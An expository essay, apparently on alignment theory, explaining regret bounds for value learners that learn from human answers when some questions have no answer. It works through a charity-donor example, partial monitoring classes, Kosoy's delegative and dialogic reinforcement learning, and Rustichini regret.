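# Regret guarantees for value learners when some human questions have no answer

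## Learning values from questions, and how regret scores the learner

A value learner is a system that acts for a person and learns what the person wants by asking questions. It begins with a set of candidate descriptions of the person's values, drops those that fit the answers badly, and picks actions that do well under the rest. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, would like to prove something about such learners before anyone relies on them. They usually seek a bound on *regret*, the total amount by which the learner falls short of a policy chosen with the person's values known from the start. Such a proof needs the answers to carry enough information, but some questions that bear on the right choice will never get a useful reply.

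In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards. Someone has to decide what earns a reward, and for most jobs that is hard. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) gives the examples of a robot that helps around the house and a car that crosses a busy city, whose behaviour is difficult to score with a formula. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to train chat assistants, relies on people's judgements instead. Typically, people compare pairs of behaviours, developers fit a model of the reward to those comparisons, and the system trains against that model. In the methods the survey covers, human feedback is the only source of truth about the objective. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) had already set the aim of building agents that behave as the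 user intends, and treated learning a reward function from feedback as the first half of the job.

A system could also watch the person instead of asking, but that tends to work less well. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that demonstrations generally do not pin down the reward, and that people often demonstrate something other than what they would want a machine to do. A question can directly address what the system is unsure about. Agents in use have been slow to take advantage of this. Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues (2025) complain that agents simply respond to users' instructions without seeking the clarifications they need. The learner in the theory asks whatever would help, as often as it would help, so it serves as a best case. If it fails because a question has no answer, a real agent could not avoid that failure by asking better questions.

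### Reward functions, queries and the feasible set

Suppose a donor gives the same sum to charity every week and lets an assistant program choose the recipient. Each week is one round, in which the program picks an action $a$ from a short list. A *reward function* $r$ assigns each action a value $r(a)$ from 0 to 1, and the donor's own reward function, $r^*$, gives each action's worth to the donor. The program is given a class of functions that contains $r^*$, but not told which one is $r^*$.

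A *query* is a question to the donor, such as how much a week's money for the food bank is worth to her, or which of two charities she prefers. Her answers can be noisy. If her considered view is 0.6, she may say 0.5 on a tired evening and 0.7 the next morning. If her answers are right on average, the program can estimate her view by asking repeatedly and taking the mean. A *policy* specifies what the program asks next and which action it takes for every possible record of past questions, answers and actions.

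Answers narrow the candidates. After ten questions many reward functions still fit, and after a thousand rather fewer. For a guarantee about the long run, what counts is the set that survives when the program has asked everything it can, as often as it likes. This is the *feasible set*: all the reward functions consistent with every answer the learner could obtain. In symbols, let $m_q(r)$ be the average answer to query $q$ from a person whose reward function is $r$. Then

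$$F = \{\, r : m_q(r) = m_q(r^*) \text{ for every query } q \text{ that the person can answer} \,\}.$$

The true $r^*$ always belongs to $F$. If it is the only member, the learner can find the donor's values to any desired accuracy by asking enough questions. Otherwise, no number of questions can tell the members apart, and which one is true is an *unanswerable question*, meaning one to which the learner will never get an informative reply, for whatever reason.

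### Regret

Over $T$ rounds the program takes actions $a_1, \dots, a_T$. Its regret is

$$R_T = T \max_a r^*(a) - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r^*(a_t)\right].$$

The first term is the total reward of the *comparator*, a policy that is given $r^*$ and takes the best action every time. The second term is the learner's expected total reward, averaged over the noise in the answers and any random choices the learner makes. A regret of 12 means that the donor ends the run, on average, 12 units worse off than if the assistant had been given $r^*$ at the start.

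The formula contains $r^*$, which the learner does not know, so an outside analyst has to calculate the regret. A regret bound is a theorem that regret stays below some value whichever member of the class is $r^*$.

What matters most about the score is how it grows with the number of rounds. Compare a learner whose regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$ with one whose regret is a tenth of $T$:

| Rounds | Regret $\sqrt{T}$ | Average per round | Regret $T/10$ | Average per round |
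| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 10 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

After 100 rounds, the $\sqrt{T}$ learner and the learner that loses a tenth of a unit per round have the same total regret. From then on, the $\sqrt{T}$ learner makes fewer or smaller mistakes as it goes on, so its average regret per round tends to zero. Regret that grows this way is called *sublinear*. The other learner has *linear* regret, because it keeps losing a tenth of a unit per round however much experience it gets. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, the alignment theorist Vanessa Kosoy (2019) treats sublinear regret as the formal meaning of "the agent learns the environment".

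A learner can reduce its regret using answers alone, without ever seeing a reward. Suppose there are two charities, worth 0.6 and 0.7 to the donor. She answers every question with a number between 0 and 1 that is right on average, and the noise in each answer is independent of the rest. Every week the program asks once about each charity, then funds the one with the higher average answer so far. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far averages of independent bounded numbers stray from their true means, the chance of a wrong ranking in week $t$ is at most $e^{-0.01t}$. Each wrong pick adds 0.1 to the regret. Summing $0.1 \times e^{-0.01t}$ over all weeks gives just under 10, so the regret stays below 10 however long the program runs.

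### An example with one missing answer

The program has three options. Action A funds a food bank near the donor's home. Action B funds an overseas health programme. Action C hands the week's decision back to the donor, who has little time for it. A is worth 0.6, C is worth 0.5, and B is worth $0.7 + 0.3u$, where $u$ is $+1$ if the health programme's benefits last and $-1$ if they fade. The value of $u$ is fixed during the run.

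| Action | Worth if $u = +1$ | Worth if $u = -1$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The program can learn every constant here from the donor's noisy answers. She can say what the food bank is worth to her, what an evening of deciding for herself is worth, and what the health programme would be worth if its benefits lasted (1.0) and if they did not (0.4). The midpoint of those last two values is 0.7, and half the distance between them is 0.3. No answer reveals $u$ itself, and her own choices when a decision comes back to her give no information about it either. The feasible set therefore has exactly two members, the two columns of the table.

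Suppose the program funds the food bank every week for 1,000 weeks. If $u = -1$, no policy could do better, so the regret is zero. If $u = +1$, the comparator collects 1,000 units from the health programme while the program collects 600, so the regret is 400. The program cannot tell whether its regret is zero or 400, and no policy keeps ordinary regret low for both values of $u$.

All this depends on the program getting answers and never seeing its reward. In the multi-armed bandit, the textbook version of such problems, the learner pulls a slot machine's lever and sees the payout. If the program could see its reward, it would only need to fund B once. A reward of 1.0 would mean $u = +1$, and a reward of 0.4 would mean $u = -1$. In the second case, the program would incur a regret of 0.2 once, then switch to A for good. With noisy rewards it would need more tries, but the principle is the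 same.

Rewards that nobody sees seem to be the normal case for human values. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy's 2023 overview of her research programme, notes that the standard theory makes an agent's goals depend on what the agent directly observes. Yet one can easily imagine agents that care about things they do not observe, such as the number of people who suffer from malaria, and Kosoy thinks humans are arguably agents of this kind. The donor cares whether patients stay well after the clinic closes, but she will not find out, so her assistant will not either.

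### Why an answer may never come

Different circumstances can lead to the same two-column table.

The donor would gladly reply, but she may not know the answer. Nobody went back to the villages to measure, and she has no better access to the facts than the program does.

The item may also be too large or complex for her to judge. Suppose a full evaluation of the health programme exists, in 900 pages of statistics, and the value of $u$ follows from it. She could work it out with a year and some training, but she has an hour. Someone who must approve a very long computer program, or an AI system's detailed plan, is in much the same position, with all the evidence available but no way to reach a usable verdict.

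She may be away, perhaps at sea without a telephone, or she may refuse to answer, perhaps because the question touches on a family matter that she will not discuss with a machine. In both cases somebody knows the answer, but it does not reach the learner. Absence is common in work with human feedback. Kaufmann and colleagues restrict their survey to methods in which the person need not be present continuously and the agent does not wait for a reply. Refusal can be informative. If she declined to answer mainly when the truth was awkward, her refusals would be evidence about $u$, and the program could learn from them. For $u$ to stay unanswerable, she must be equally likely to stay silent under both of its values.

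Finally, she may have no settled preference to report. Suppose B now funds an animal sanctuary, and $u$ is how much an animal's suffering counts relative to a person's hunger. She leans one way on Monday and the other on Tuesday, and further thought might not settle the question. A program that sees only her answers may be unable to distinguish this from noise. Replies averaging 0.7 could come from a firm view reported carelessly or from honest answers given without a firm view.

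When she lacks the facts, cannot digest them or does not reply, a true reward function still exists. The regret formula is then well defined, even though the learner cannot evaluate it, and an analyst can reason about both columns of the table knowing that one of them is right. When her preference is unsettled, there may be no true reward function, in which case $r^*$ in the formula is undefined.

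The remedies differ as well. Someone could pay for a survey of the villages, summarise the 900 pages, or wait for the ship to dock. But without a remedy, the program has the same feasible set whether the donor cannot know the answer or will not give it, and the mathematics depends only on that set.

### Kosoy's programme and dialogic reinforcement learning

Much of the interest in regret bounds for value learning comes from Kosoy's programme. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes it as a search for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would let one build a model in which a particular AI design is provably aligned. Such a proof would reduce the question of whether the real system is safe to whether the model's assumptions hold, which Kosoy considers a much better position than trusting a chain of plausible steps. She wants the guarantee to hold for each hypothesis in the class,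 not just on average across them, since people live in one particular world. On this view, an agent has learned a fact when it behaves optimally given that fact. Someone also has to check that an AI system will have enough information to learn human values in a practical amount of time, and this check fails when the system's questions are unanswerable.

A regret bound guarantees performance on an objective, so it implies safety only if the objective measures safety. *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety* gives a deliberately silly example: if the objective is not to kill anyone, an AI that provably scores well on it will not kill many people. The essay's author is sceptical about how far this can go, and expects that for advanced systems that actively build and revise their own picture of the world, researchers would have to rule out strange failures directly before they could prove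 any regret bound. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda*, a related programme, seeks a bound on how much true reward a system loses by maximising a learned reward function that is some measurable distance from the true one.

Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning is an early worked example of a learner that can turn to a person for help. It addresses traps, which are irreversible mistakes that cause linear regret by themselves. Suppose that in one world action *a* earns 1 every round, but using action *b* even once drops the reward to 0 forever, and that in a second world the two actions are swapped. A learner that does not know which world it is in has linear regret in at least one of them. Kosoy's learner can delegate, letting a human advisor take the action and watching what the advisor does. She assumes that the advisor never steps into a trap and takes the best long-term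 action with at least some small probability. Under those assumptions, if the learner plans over a horizon of roughly $n$ rounds, its regret grows like $n^{3/4}$ and the number of delegations like $n^{1/4}$. For $n$ = 10,000, these are 1,000 and 10, before constant factors that may be large.

But that learner knows the reward function in advance and has yet to learn how the world works. By assumption, the advisor also has something to contribute in every state.

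*Dialogic reinforcement learning*, another of Kosoy's proposals, treats the user's values as part of what the AI must learn by asking questions. Its formal core is a small game with sets of actions, queries and annotations. A query is an expression in a formal language and is usually too intricate for a person to read, so the AI attaches an annotation explaining it in ordinary words. The user judges whether the explanation is fair before answering. In each round, the AI either poses an annotated query or takes an action. An action earns a reward between 0 and 1 and ends the game, so the AI cannot learn from the reward.

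Kosoy sorts queries into "good", "bad" and "ugly". A good query returns the user's expected value for the quantity it describes. A bad query returns nothing. An ugly query ends the game with zero reward. It represents a question that manipulates or damages the person who reads it. The AI starts with a probability distribution over what the user might believe, and must get close to the best possible expected reward while asking few questions.

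The expectation is the user's. Kosoy calls regret *subjective* when the comparator is an agent that has all of the user's beliefs from the start but no further knowledge of the true situation. Suppose the donor cannot know whether the health programme works but gives it a probability $p$. Then B is worth $0.4 + 0.6p$ to her, which beats the food bank whenever $p$ is above one third. If she can report $p$, she does not need to know $u$, and an assistant that funds B at $p = 1/2$ has zero subjective regret. But if in fact $u = -1$, a thousand weeks of B leave it with an ordinary regret of 200. If she cannot put a number on $p$ either, or does not reply, the query is a bad one and the assistant again has two columns and no way to choose between them.

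The game allows for bad queries, and its rules don't ensure that the good ones are enough. Kosoy poses it as an open problem to find conditions under which a worthwhile bound holds. In her account of the wider scheme, she wants to assume little about the user's competence. If users change their answers, the AI believes the later one. If they contradict themselves, the AI explains the contradiction and asks them to resolve it. If they don't answer some questions, she suggests either assuming that the answerable questions are sufficient or accepting a weaker regret bound, in which the comparator knows every obtainable answer instead of everything the user believes.

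In the donor's case, the assumption of sufficiency would hold if B were worth $0.7 + 0.05u$. B would then be worth 0.75 or 0.65, better than the food bank either way, so the missing answer would do no harm. With 0.3 in place of 0.05, the assumption is false.

The weaker bound is more promising but less definite than it looks. An agent that knows every obtainable answer can narrow the truth to two columns, but that doesn't determine whether it should pick A, B or C. It might judge each option by its value in the worse column, by its larger possible loss, or by its average across the columns, weighted by the probabilities that the AI started with, which the donor never endorsed. Each rule gives a different comparator, so "low regret" means something different under each.

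The most recent work in the programme, Kosoy and Pathak's *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026), studies the worst case. Its hypotheses describe only part of the environment and leave the rest to an adversary, and it measures regret against the best reward that the true hypothesis guarantees whatever the adversary does. The motivation is alignment, where AI systems have only partial information about the goals of the people they serve. However, the learner sees the outcome of every action and can compute its reward from that outcome, and the model includes no user or queries.

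## When missing answers put ordinary regret out of reach

No policy keeps the donor's regret low for both values of $u$. The proof takes a few lines and applies to any value learner whose questions do not rule out either of two reward functions with different optimal actions.

### Two reward functions, one set of answers

Suppose that a person with reward function $r_1$ and a person with reward function $r_2$ would give the same answers to every query with the same probabilities. Equal average answers are not enough, because if the donor's replies varied more from day to day when the health programme's benefits fade, the learner could infer $u$ from the variation. Suppose also that no action is best under both functions, and that the answers are the learner's only evidence about which function is correct, so it never observes its reward.

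The learner then behaves the same way whether $r_1$ or $r_2$ is the true function. Its first question doesn't depend on the person's values, so the first answer has the same distribution under both. Its second move depends only on that answer and any randomness the learner uses, so that move also has the same distribution, and the same reasoning applies through the last round. So $N_a$, the expected number of rounds in which the learner takes action $a$, is the same in both cases.

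Let $g_1(a)$ be the amount by which action $a$ falls short of the best action under $r_1$, and $g_2(a)$ the same amount under $r_2$. Adding the two regrets gives

$$R_T(r_1) + R_T(r_2) = \sum_a N_a\,[g_1(a) + g_2(a)] \;\ge\; cT, \qquad c = \min_a\,[g_1(a) + g_2(a)],$$

because the numbers $N_a$ add up to $T$. With a finite list of actions, $c$ is above zero, since an action with no shortfall under either function would be best under both. So at least one of the two regrets is $cT/2$ or more, which is linear.

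In the donor's case the two shortfalls add up to 0.4 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.6 for C. The inequality therefore gives a loss of at least 0.1 per round in one column, but the exact minimum is slightly higher. C is worth 0.1 less than A in both columns, so picking it never helps. If the program picks B with probability $p$ and A otherwise, it loses $0.4(1-p)$ per round when $u = +1$ and $0.2p$ when $u = -1$. Raising $p$ reduces the first loss and increases the second, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. At $p = 2/3$, both are $2/15$, or about 0.133.

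A program that changes $p$ as it goes along can do no better. If we weight the column $u = +1$ by 1/3 and the column $u = -1$ by 2/3, the weighted loss is $0.4/3 = 2/15$ from A, $2/15$ from B and $7/30$ from C. The weighted loss is therefore at least 2/15 in every round, whatever the program does. Since the larger of two numbers is never below their weighted average, the program's average loss per round must be at least 2/15 in one of the columns. It can reach this minimum without randomizing by funding the health programme 666 times and the food bank 333 times over 999 weeks, which gives a regret of 133.2 in both columns.

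The size of the floor depends on both possible mistakes. If B beats A by $x$ in one column and trails it by $y$ in the other, the same calculation gives a floor of $xy/(x+y)$. This is always below the smaller of $x$ and $y$, so a missing answer forces high regret only if both mistakes are large. With 0.11 in place of 0.3, B would be better by 0.21 or worse by 0.01, and the floor would be just under 0.01 per round.

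One can also read the weights 1/3 and 2/3 as probabilities. If a program gives $u = +1$ a probability of 1/3, its expected loss is 2/15 per round whether it picks A or B, and no other probability makes the expected loss of its best choice higher. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Minimax Regret in Partial Monitoring*, proved a general version of this. For repeated decisions with finitely many actions, the lowest achievable worst-case regret equals the best policy's expected regret under the least favourable prior probabilities. With a more favourable prior, such as a probability of 0.9 for $u = +1$, the program would always pick B and its expected loss would be only 0.02 per round, but its regret would still be linear.

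### Partial monitoring

*Partial monitoring* is the theory of repeated decisions in which the learner sees a signal that need not reveal its loss. It provides a test for whether the signals are enough. A finite game has a finite list of actions $a$, a finite list of outcomes $x$, a table of losses $L(a,x)$ and a table of signals $\Phi(a,x)$. The learner knows both tables. Before play starts, an adversary secretly chooses one outcome for each round. In each round the learner picks an action and incurs the loss, but sees only the signal. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action for that sequence of outcomes.

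The donor's example becomes such a game if a week's outcome is the value of $u$ and the loss is one minus the worth of the action:

| Action | Loss if $u = +1$ | Loss if $u = -1$ | Signal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.4 | 0.4 | always blank |
| B | 0 | 0.6 | always blank |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 | always blank |

The questions about constants are gone because their answers are already in the table. The adversary may now change $u$ from week to week, which makes the game slightly more general. It may also keep $u$ fixed, so the floor of 2/15 still applies.

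A game is *globally observable* if the signals suffice to estimate the loss difference between any two actions that could be optimal. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2019), in *Exploration by Optimisation in Partial Monitoring*, give the formal version. For two such actions $a$ and $b$, one must be able to assign a number $w(c,\sigma)$ to each action $c$ and signal $\sigma$ so that

$$L(a,x) - L(b,x) = \sum_c w\big(c, \Phi(c,x)\big) \quad \text{for every outcome } x.$$

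The learner can then sample the actions, add up the numbers assigned to the signals, and estimate the difference correctly on average. In the donor's game, the left side for A and B is 0.4 when $u = +1$ and $-0.2$ when $u = -1$. The signals are blank, so the right side is the same number in both cases and the equation has no solution.

Now suppose that funding the health programme brings back a truthful report, "lasted" or "faded". Assigning 0.4 to "lasted", $-0.2$ to "faded" and zero to everything else solves the equation. The program also gets the information from B itself, one of the two actions it is trying to compare. This is *local observability*. Two actions are neighbours if they can tie for best, and in a locally observable game the learner can estimate the difference between neighbours by playing only those two. (The definition is slightly looser for games that contain actions which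 can tie for best but never win outright.)

Suppose instead that B brings no report, but the donor telephones someone in the villages whenever a decision comes back to her, so her choice shows that week's $u$. The game is globally observable, because the program can now learn the difference between A and B from C's signals. But it isn't locally observable, because the program can learn this only by taking C, which it knows to be worse than A.

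### Four rates of regret

Every finite game falls into one of four classes according to its minimax regret, the lowest worst-case regret that any policy can achieve. Researchers call the classes trivial, easy, hard and hopeless. The donor's example can be altered to land in each:

| Version of the example | Class | Minimax regret |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B is worth $0.7 + 0.05u$, so it is always best | Trivial | 0 |
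| Funding B reveals $u$ | Easy | order $T^{1/2}$ |
| Only handing back the decision reveals $u$ | Hard | order $T^{2/3}$ |
| Nothing reveals $u$ | Hopeless | order $T$ |

For games with two outcomes, *Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (Antos, Bartók and colleagues, 2011) showed how to determine a game's class from its tables, except for some borderline games. The method first discards dominated actions, those that are never the sole best choice for any probabilities of the outcomes. If one action remains, the game is trivial. If two or more remain and no action, including the discarded ones, reveals the outcome, the game is hopeless. The donor's original game is hopeless because A and B both remain and every signal is blank. Any other game is hard if the learner ever has to decide between two neighbouring actions that both reveal nothing, and easy otherwise. Over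 about a decade, several groups extended the classification to any finite number of outcomes.

A rough calculation explains the exponents. Suppose the average losses of two actions differ by $\Delta$. The learner can ignore the difference, which adds at most $\Delta T$ to its regret, or collect the roughly $1/\Delta^2$ signals needed to detect it. In an easy game, each signal adds about $\Delta$ to the regret, because the learner gets it by playing an action that is at worst slightly inferior. Detection then adds about $1/\Delta$ in total. The worst case for the learner is the $\Delta$ at which ignoring and detecting the difference add the same regret. This happens at $\Delta = T^{-1/2}$, where the regret is about $T^{1/2}$. In a hard game, each signal adds a fixed amount, so detection adds about $1/\Delta^2$. The two amounts are equal at $\Delta = T^{-1/3}$, which makes the regret about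 $T^{2/3}$. In a hopeless game, the learner cannot detect the difference at all, so the adversary can choose a large one.

Over a million rounds, these rates give a regret of 1,000 for an easy game and 10,000 for a hard one, before constant factors. The regret in the donor's original game is at least 133,333.

Antos and colleagues give two examples. An orchard can sell an apple untasted or taste it, which shows whether it is rotten but makes it unsaleable. Tasting is the best action when most apples are rotten, so the learner can sometimes get information without extra loss, and the game is easy. A spam filter can ask the user for the correct label, but asking always incurs as much loss as a wrong classification, so it is never the best action and the game is hard.

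A game can also be easy when the learner can ask a question for a modest fee. Lattimore and Szepesvári describe a game in which the learner either guesses heads or tails without finding out whether it was right, or pays a fee to see the coin. If the fee is a quarter of the loss from a wrong guess, paying is the best choice whenever the coin is close to fair. A learner that can't decide between heads and tails should therefore pay even if it has no use for the information. For a value learner, the analogous case is a question that burdens a person only slightly compared with the harm of the mistake her answer could prevent.

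The class of a game depends only on the two tables, so the designer of a learner can work it out before running anything and use it to check whether a proposed set of questions is sufficient. However, the class describes only how regret grows with $T$, and the constant factors can be large. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove a bound of $2mk^{3/2}\sqrt{3T\log k}$ for most easy games, where $k$ is the number of actions and $m$ the largest number of different signals that any action can produce. For the version of the donor's example in which B reveals $u$, $k = 3$ and $m = 2$, so the bound after 1,000 weeks is about 1,190. No program could lose that much in 1,000 weeks, and the bound remains too large to be useful to the donor for decades.

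A game is hopeless only by the standard of ordinary regret. The economist Aldo Rustichini, whose 1999 work started the field, used a weaker standard, now called Rustichini regret, that also makes sense for hopeless games.

### Which differences the answers must reveal

The linear version of the theory fits people's values better, because they don't come as a short table of outcomes. Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause (2020), in *Information Directed Sampling for Linear Partial Monitoring*, represent the unknown as a list of numbers $\theta$. Each action $a$ has a known list of features $\phi_a$, and its worth is the inner product $\phi_a \cdot \theta$, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In their model, taking an action produces a signal that is also linear in $\theta$, with noise added. For a learner that asks questions freely, let $m_q \cdot \theta$ be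 the average answer to query $q$.

The *span* of the answers is the set of all lists formed by scaling the $m_q$ and adding them together. A missing answer does no lasting harm if $\phi_a - \phi_b$ lies in this span for every pair of actions that could be optimal. Then $\phi_a - \phi_b = \sum_q w_q m_q$ for some weights $w_q$, and the learner can find the difference in worth by applying the same weights to the average answers. If the condition fails for some pair, there is a direction $v$ with $m_q \cdot v = 0$ for every query but $(\phi_a - \phi_b) \cdot v \neq 0$. If $\theta$ can move far enough along $v$, doing so changes which action is better without changing any answer, which recreates the pair of reward functions in the two-worlds argument.

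In the donor's example, let $\theta = (\alpha, \beta, \gamma, u)$, where the first three entries are the constants 0.6, 0.7 and 0.5. Her answers reveal each constant separately, so their span contains every list whose last entry is zero. The features are

$$\phi_A = (1,0,0,0), \quad \phi_B = (0,1,0,0.3), \quad \phi_C = (0,0,1,0),$$

and $\phi_B - \phi_A = (-1,1,0,0.3)$ lies outside the span because of the 0.3.

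Now suppose all three actions depend on $u$ in the same way, so that A is worth $0.6 + 0.3u$, B is worth $0.7 + 0.3u$ and C is worth $0.5 + 0.3u$. For example, $u$ might represent whether the tax office will eventually allow a deduction on the donor's gifts, whoever receives them. The difference between B and A becomes $(-1,1,0,0)$, which lies in the span. B is better by 0.1 whatever the value of $u$, and the program can learn this from noisy answers about the constants, with regret that stays bounded however long it runs. The donor still never learns $u$, which matters to her because 1,000 weeks of B are worth 1,000 units if $u = +1$ and only 400 if $u = -1$. But the program's choices can't affect that gap, so regret does not include it.

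The condition depends on what the learner may assume in advance. *Linear Partial Monitoring for Sequential Decision Making* (Kirschner, Lattimore and Krause, 2023) refines it to count only directions in which two admissible values of $\theta$ can differ. The paper gives the example of a game with no informative signals, where one action gives a reward of 1 under either of two outcomes and the other gives 0. If $\theta$ has to be a pair of probabilities, the first action is always best and the learner has nothing to find out. If $\theta$ may be any short vector, its entries can be negative, so the second action may be better, and every learner has linear regret for some admissible $\theta$. Similarly, with $0.7 + 0.05u$ in place of $0.7 + 0.3u$, a learner that knows $u$ is never below $-1$ doesn't need an answer about $u$.

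*Instance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Nonstochastic Linear Partial Monitoring* (Di Gennaro, Eldowa and Cesa-Bianchi, 2025) extends these results to games in which an adversary chooses a new loss vector every round. With finitely many actions, the rates are again $T^{1/2}$ for locally observable games and $T^{2/3}$ for globally observable ones, and the algorithm runs efficiently for many kinds of loss. If the span condition fails, regret is linear, provided that at least two distinct actions could be optimal and the losses can vary in every direction. The paper also cites Lattimore's result that every exponent from 1/2 to 1 occurs in games with infinitely many outcomes and no linear structure, so the division into four classes is specific to simpler games.

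Their bounds also show how regret depends on the quality of the signals. In one of their games, the signal from an action mixes the action's own loss, with weight $\varepsilon$, and the average loss of all actions. For any $\varepsilon$ above zero the game is easy, since subtracting two signals and dividing by $\varepsilon$ gives the difference in loss. At $\varepsilon = 0$ all signals are the same and the game is hopeless. If the answers are noisy, dividing by $\varepsilon = 0.01$ multiplies the error by 100, so the learner needs 10,000 times as many answers for the same accuracy. A comparison that would take ten weekly answers at $\varepsilon = 1$ would then take nearly 2,000 years, so the donor would have no reason to call the question answerable, even though it is under the theory's definition.

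### Rebuilding a missing answer from smaller ones

The span condition also means that a learner can make up for a missing answer by finding other questions whose answers combine into it. Suppose the donor will not value any of three charities individually, but will give averages: 0.55 for the food bank and a school together, 0.6 for the school and a clinic together, and 0.6 for all three. Three times 0.6 minus twice 0.55 gives 0.7 for the clinic, and similar sums give 0.6 for the food bank and 0.5 for the school. Di Gennaro and colleagues study a game of this form, in which each action shows only an average over itself and its neighbours in a network. The game is globally observable exactly when the learner can recover the individual values from the averages. If there are only two charities and the donor gives only their average, the learner cannot recover their separate values.

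Comparisons work similarly. In a game that Kirschner and colleagues propose, the learner can compare only certain pairs of options, and each comparison shows, with noise, how much better one is than the other. For two options it can't compare directly, the learner adds up the differences along a chain of pairs linking them. The game is globally observable if such chains connect all the options that could be best, and the bound on regret rises with the length of the longest chain needed. A donor who finds it painful to weigh her neighbours against strangers abroad might still compare both the health programme and the food bank with a local school. If the health programme is worth 0.5 more than the school and the school is worth 0.1 less than the food bank, then the health programme is worth 0.4 more than the food bank, and $u = +1$.

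Yan and Lipton (2024), in *A theoretical case-study of Scalable Oversight in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to outputs too large for a person to judge. A task takes $H_h \times H_l$ steps, but people can reliably judge only stretches of at most $\max(H_h, H_l)$ steps. Their running example is a long essay. If the essay makes 20 points and spends up to 200 words on each, a rater can't grade all of its up to 4,000 words, but she can grade the 200 words on one point or the list of 20 points. A high-level policy chooses the points, and low-level policies write them up.

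The method relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that the worth of the whole is the sum of the rewards for its steps. It also assumes that the learner has a *goal function*, which turns an instruction such as "add an argument about cost" into a definite state that the essay should reach, and that for every such state, some low-level policy is certain to reach it.

If the rater gives numerical scores, judgements of single passages are enough. Simply adding up the scores would still go wrong, because a passage can score well yet leave the essay in a state from which nothing good can follow, and a rater who reads only that passage won't notice. Yan and Lipton therefore add a bonus for ending in the goal state. The bonus is at least $2H_hH_l$, or 8,000 in the example, while a whole essay can score at most 4,000. When low-level policies reach their goals, the high-level choices become predictable.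 The total regret is then at most the sum of the regrets on the separate subtasks plus a term that grows like the square root of the number of attempts, ignoring logarithmic factors. With a standard learning algorithm for the subtasks, this bound grows like the square root of the number of essays.

Ordinal feedback, in which the rater only says which of two passages is better, is not always enough to keep regret low. Suppose the rater compares drafts of the argument about cost only with each other, and does the same for the argument about fairness. Anything the drafts of one argument share cancels out, including how much that argument is worth making. Yan and Lipton prove that such feedback can be insufficient, using two worlds that produce the same passage comparisons. In one, the first high-level action, such as making the cost argument, is worth a constant amount more than the second;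 in the other, it is worth that much less. A learner that doesn't randomise loses the full constant in one of these worlds, however many comparisons it collects. A learner that randomises still loses at least half of it on average in one of them.

Comparisons of outlines can supply the information missing from passage comparisons, and outlines are short enough for a person to compare. But the rater must know or assume how well the system will write up each point. Assuming perfect execution is easier but biases the result, because the actual passages fall short. Under that assumption, with $N_l$ passage comparisons and $N_h$ outline comparisons, the shortfall of the learned policy shrinks like $N_l^{-1/4} + N_h^{-1/2}$. If she judges outlines by the system's current ability instead, the shortfall shrinks like $N_l^{-1/2} + N_h^{-1/2}$, but she has to keep track of that ability as it improves.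 With 10,000 passage comparisons, the first term is 0.1 if she assumes perfect execution and 0.01 if she uses current ability, ignoring constants. She doesn't need to judge outlines at all when the passage comparisons already cover every feature difference between them.

These guarantees compare the learner with the best policy for reaching the goals it was given, so a learner with a poor goal function can write poor essays and still have low regret. Yan and Lipton note that a learner with several candidate goal functions can compete with the best of them, but it is limited to those candidates. The guarantees depend just as much on the assumption that the worth of the whole is the sum of the worth of its parts. The donor who cannot digest a 900-page evaluation might grade it chapter by chapter, and if the chapters contribute separately to the verdict, their scores add up to $u$. But a clinical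 trial in one chapter may be sound only if a sampling method described 600 pages later is sound too. If she can see that only by reading both chapters together, and she doesn't have time, the program still faces the floor of 2/15 per round.

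## Regret against the best worst-case policy

The donor's program cannot keep its ordinary regret low, because the comparator is chosen using $u$, which the program never learns. *Minimizing Regret* (Rustichini, 1998 working paper; journal article 1999) studies repeated games in which a player never sees the opponent's move, only a random signal that depends on both players' moves. Its comparator is chosen using only how often each action produces each signal, which a learner can find out, and is the best policy for the worst case that those frequencies allow.

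### The benchmark

From here on, $x$ is a probability distribution over outcomes. In the donor's game it amounts to the share of weeks in which $u = +1$. A *mixed action* $\pi$ gives each action a probability, and $L(\pi, x)$ is its expected loss. Two distributions $x$ and $y$ are *indistinguishable*, written $x \sim y$, if every action produces each signal with the same probability under both. Lattimore (2022), in *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring*, builds Rustichini's regret from two quantities:

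$$V(\pi, x) = \max_{y \sim x} L(\pi, y), \qquad V^*(x) = \min_{\pi} V(\pi, x).$$

$V(\pi, x)$ is the worst-case loss of $\pi$ over everything that the signals cannot tell apart from $x$. $V^*(x)$ is the benchmark, the lowest worst-case loss that any mixed action achieves. If the learner uses mixed actions $\pi_1, \dots, \pi_T$ while the outcomes follow distributions $x_1, \dots, x_T$ with average $\bar{x}$, its *Rustichini regret* is

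$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} V(\pi_t, x_t)\right] - T\,V^*(\bar{x}).$$

Regret here is the benchmark policy's worst-case reward minus the learner's worst-case reward. The first term is the *maximin value*, the highest reward that a policy can guarantee under every reward function in the feasible set.

*Strategies for prediction under imperfect monitoring* (Lugosi, Mannor and Stoltz, 2008) uses the same benchmark but measures the learner by the reward it actually earns. Lattimore's version is at least as strict, because the true distribution is always one of the indistinguishable ones, so the learner's real expected loss cannot exceed its worst-case loss. A bound on regret in his version therefore also bounds the expected regret in theirs.

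Lugosi and colleagues also explain why a learner cannot promise more than the best worst-case reward. Even a learner given the exact frequency of every signal before play begins cannot determine which of the indistinguishable distributions it faces.

### Matching pennies in the dark

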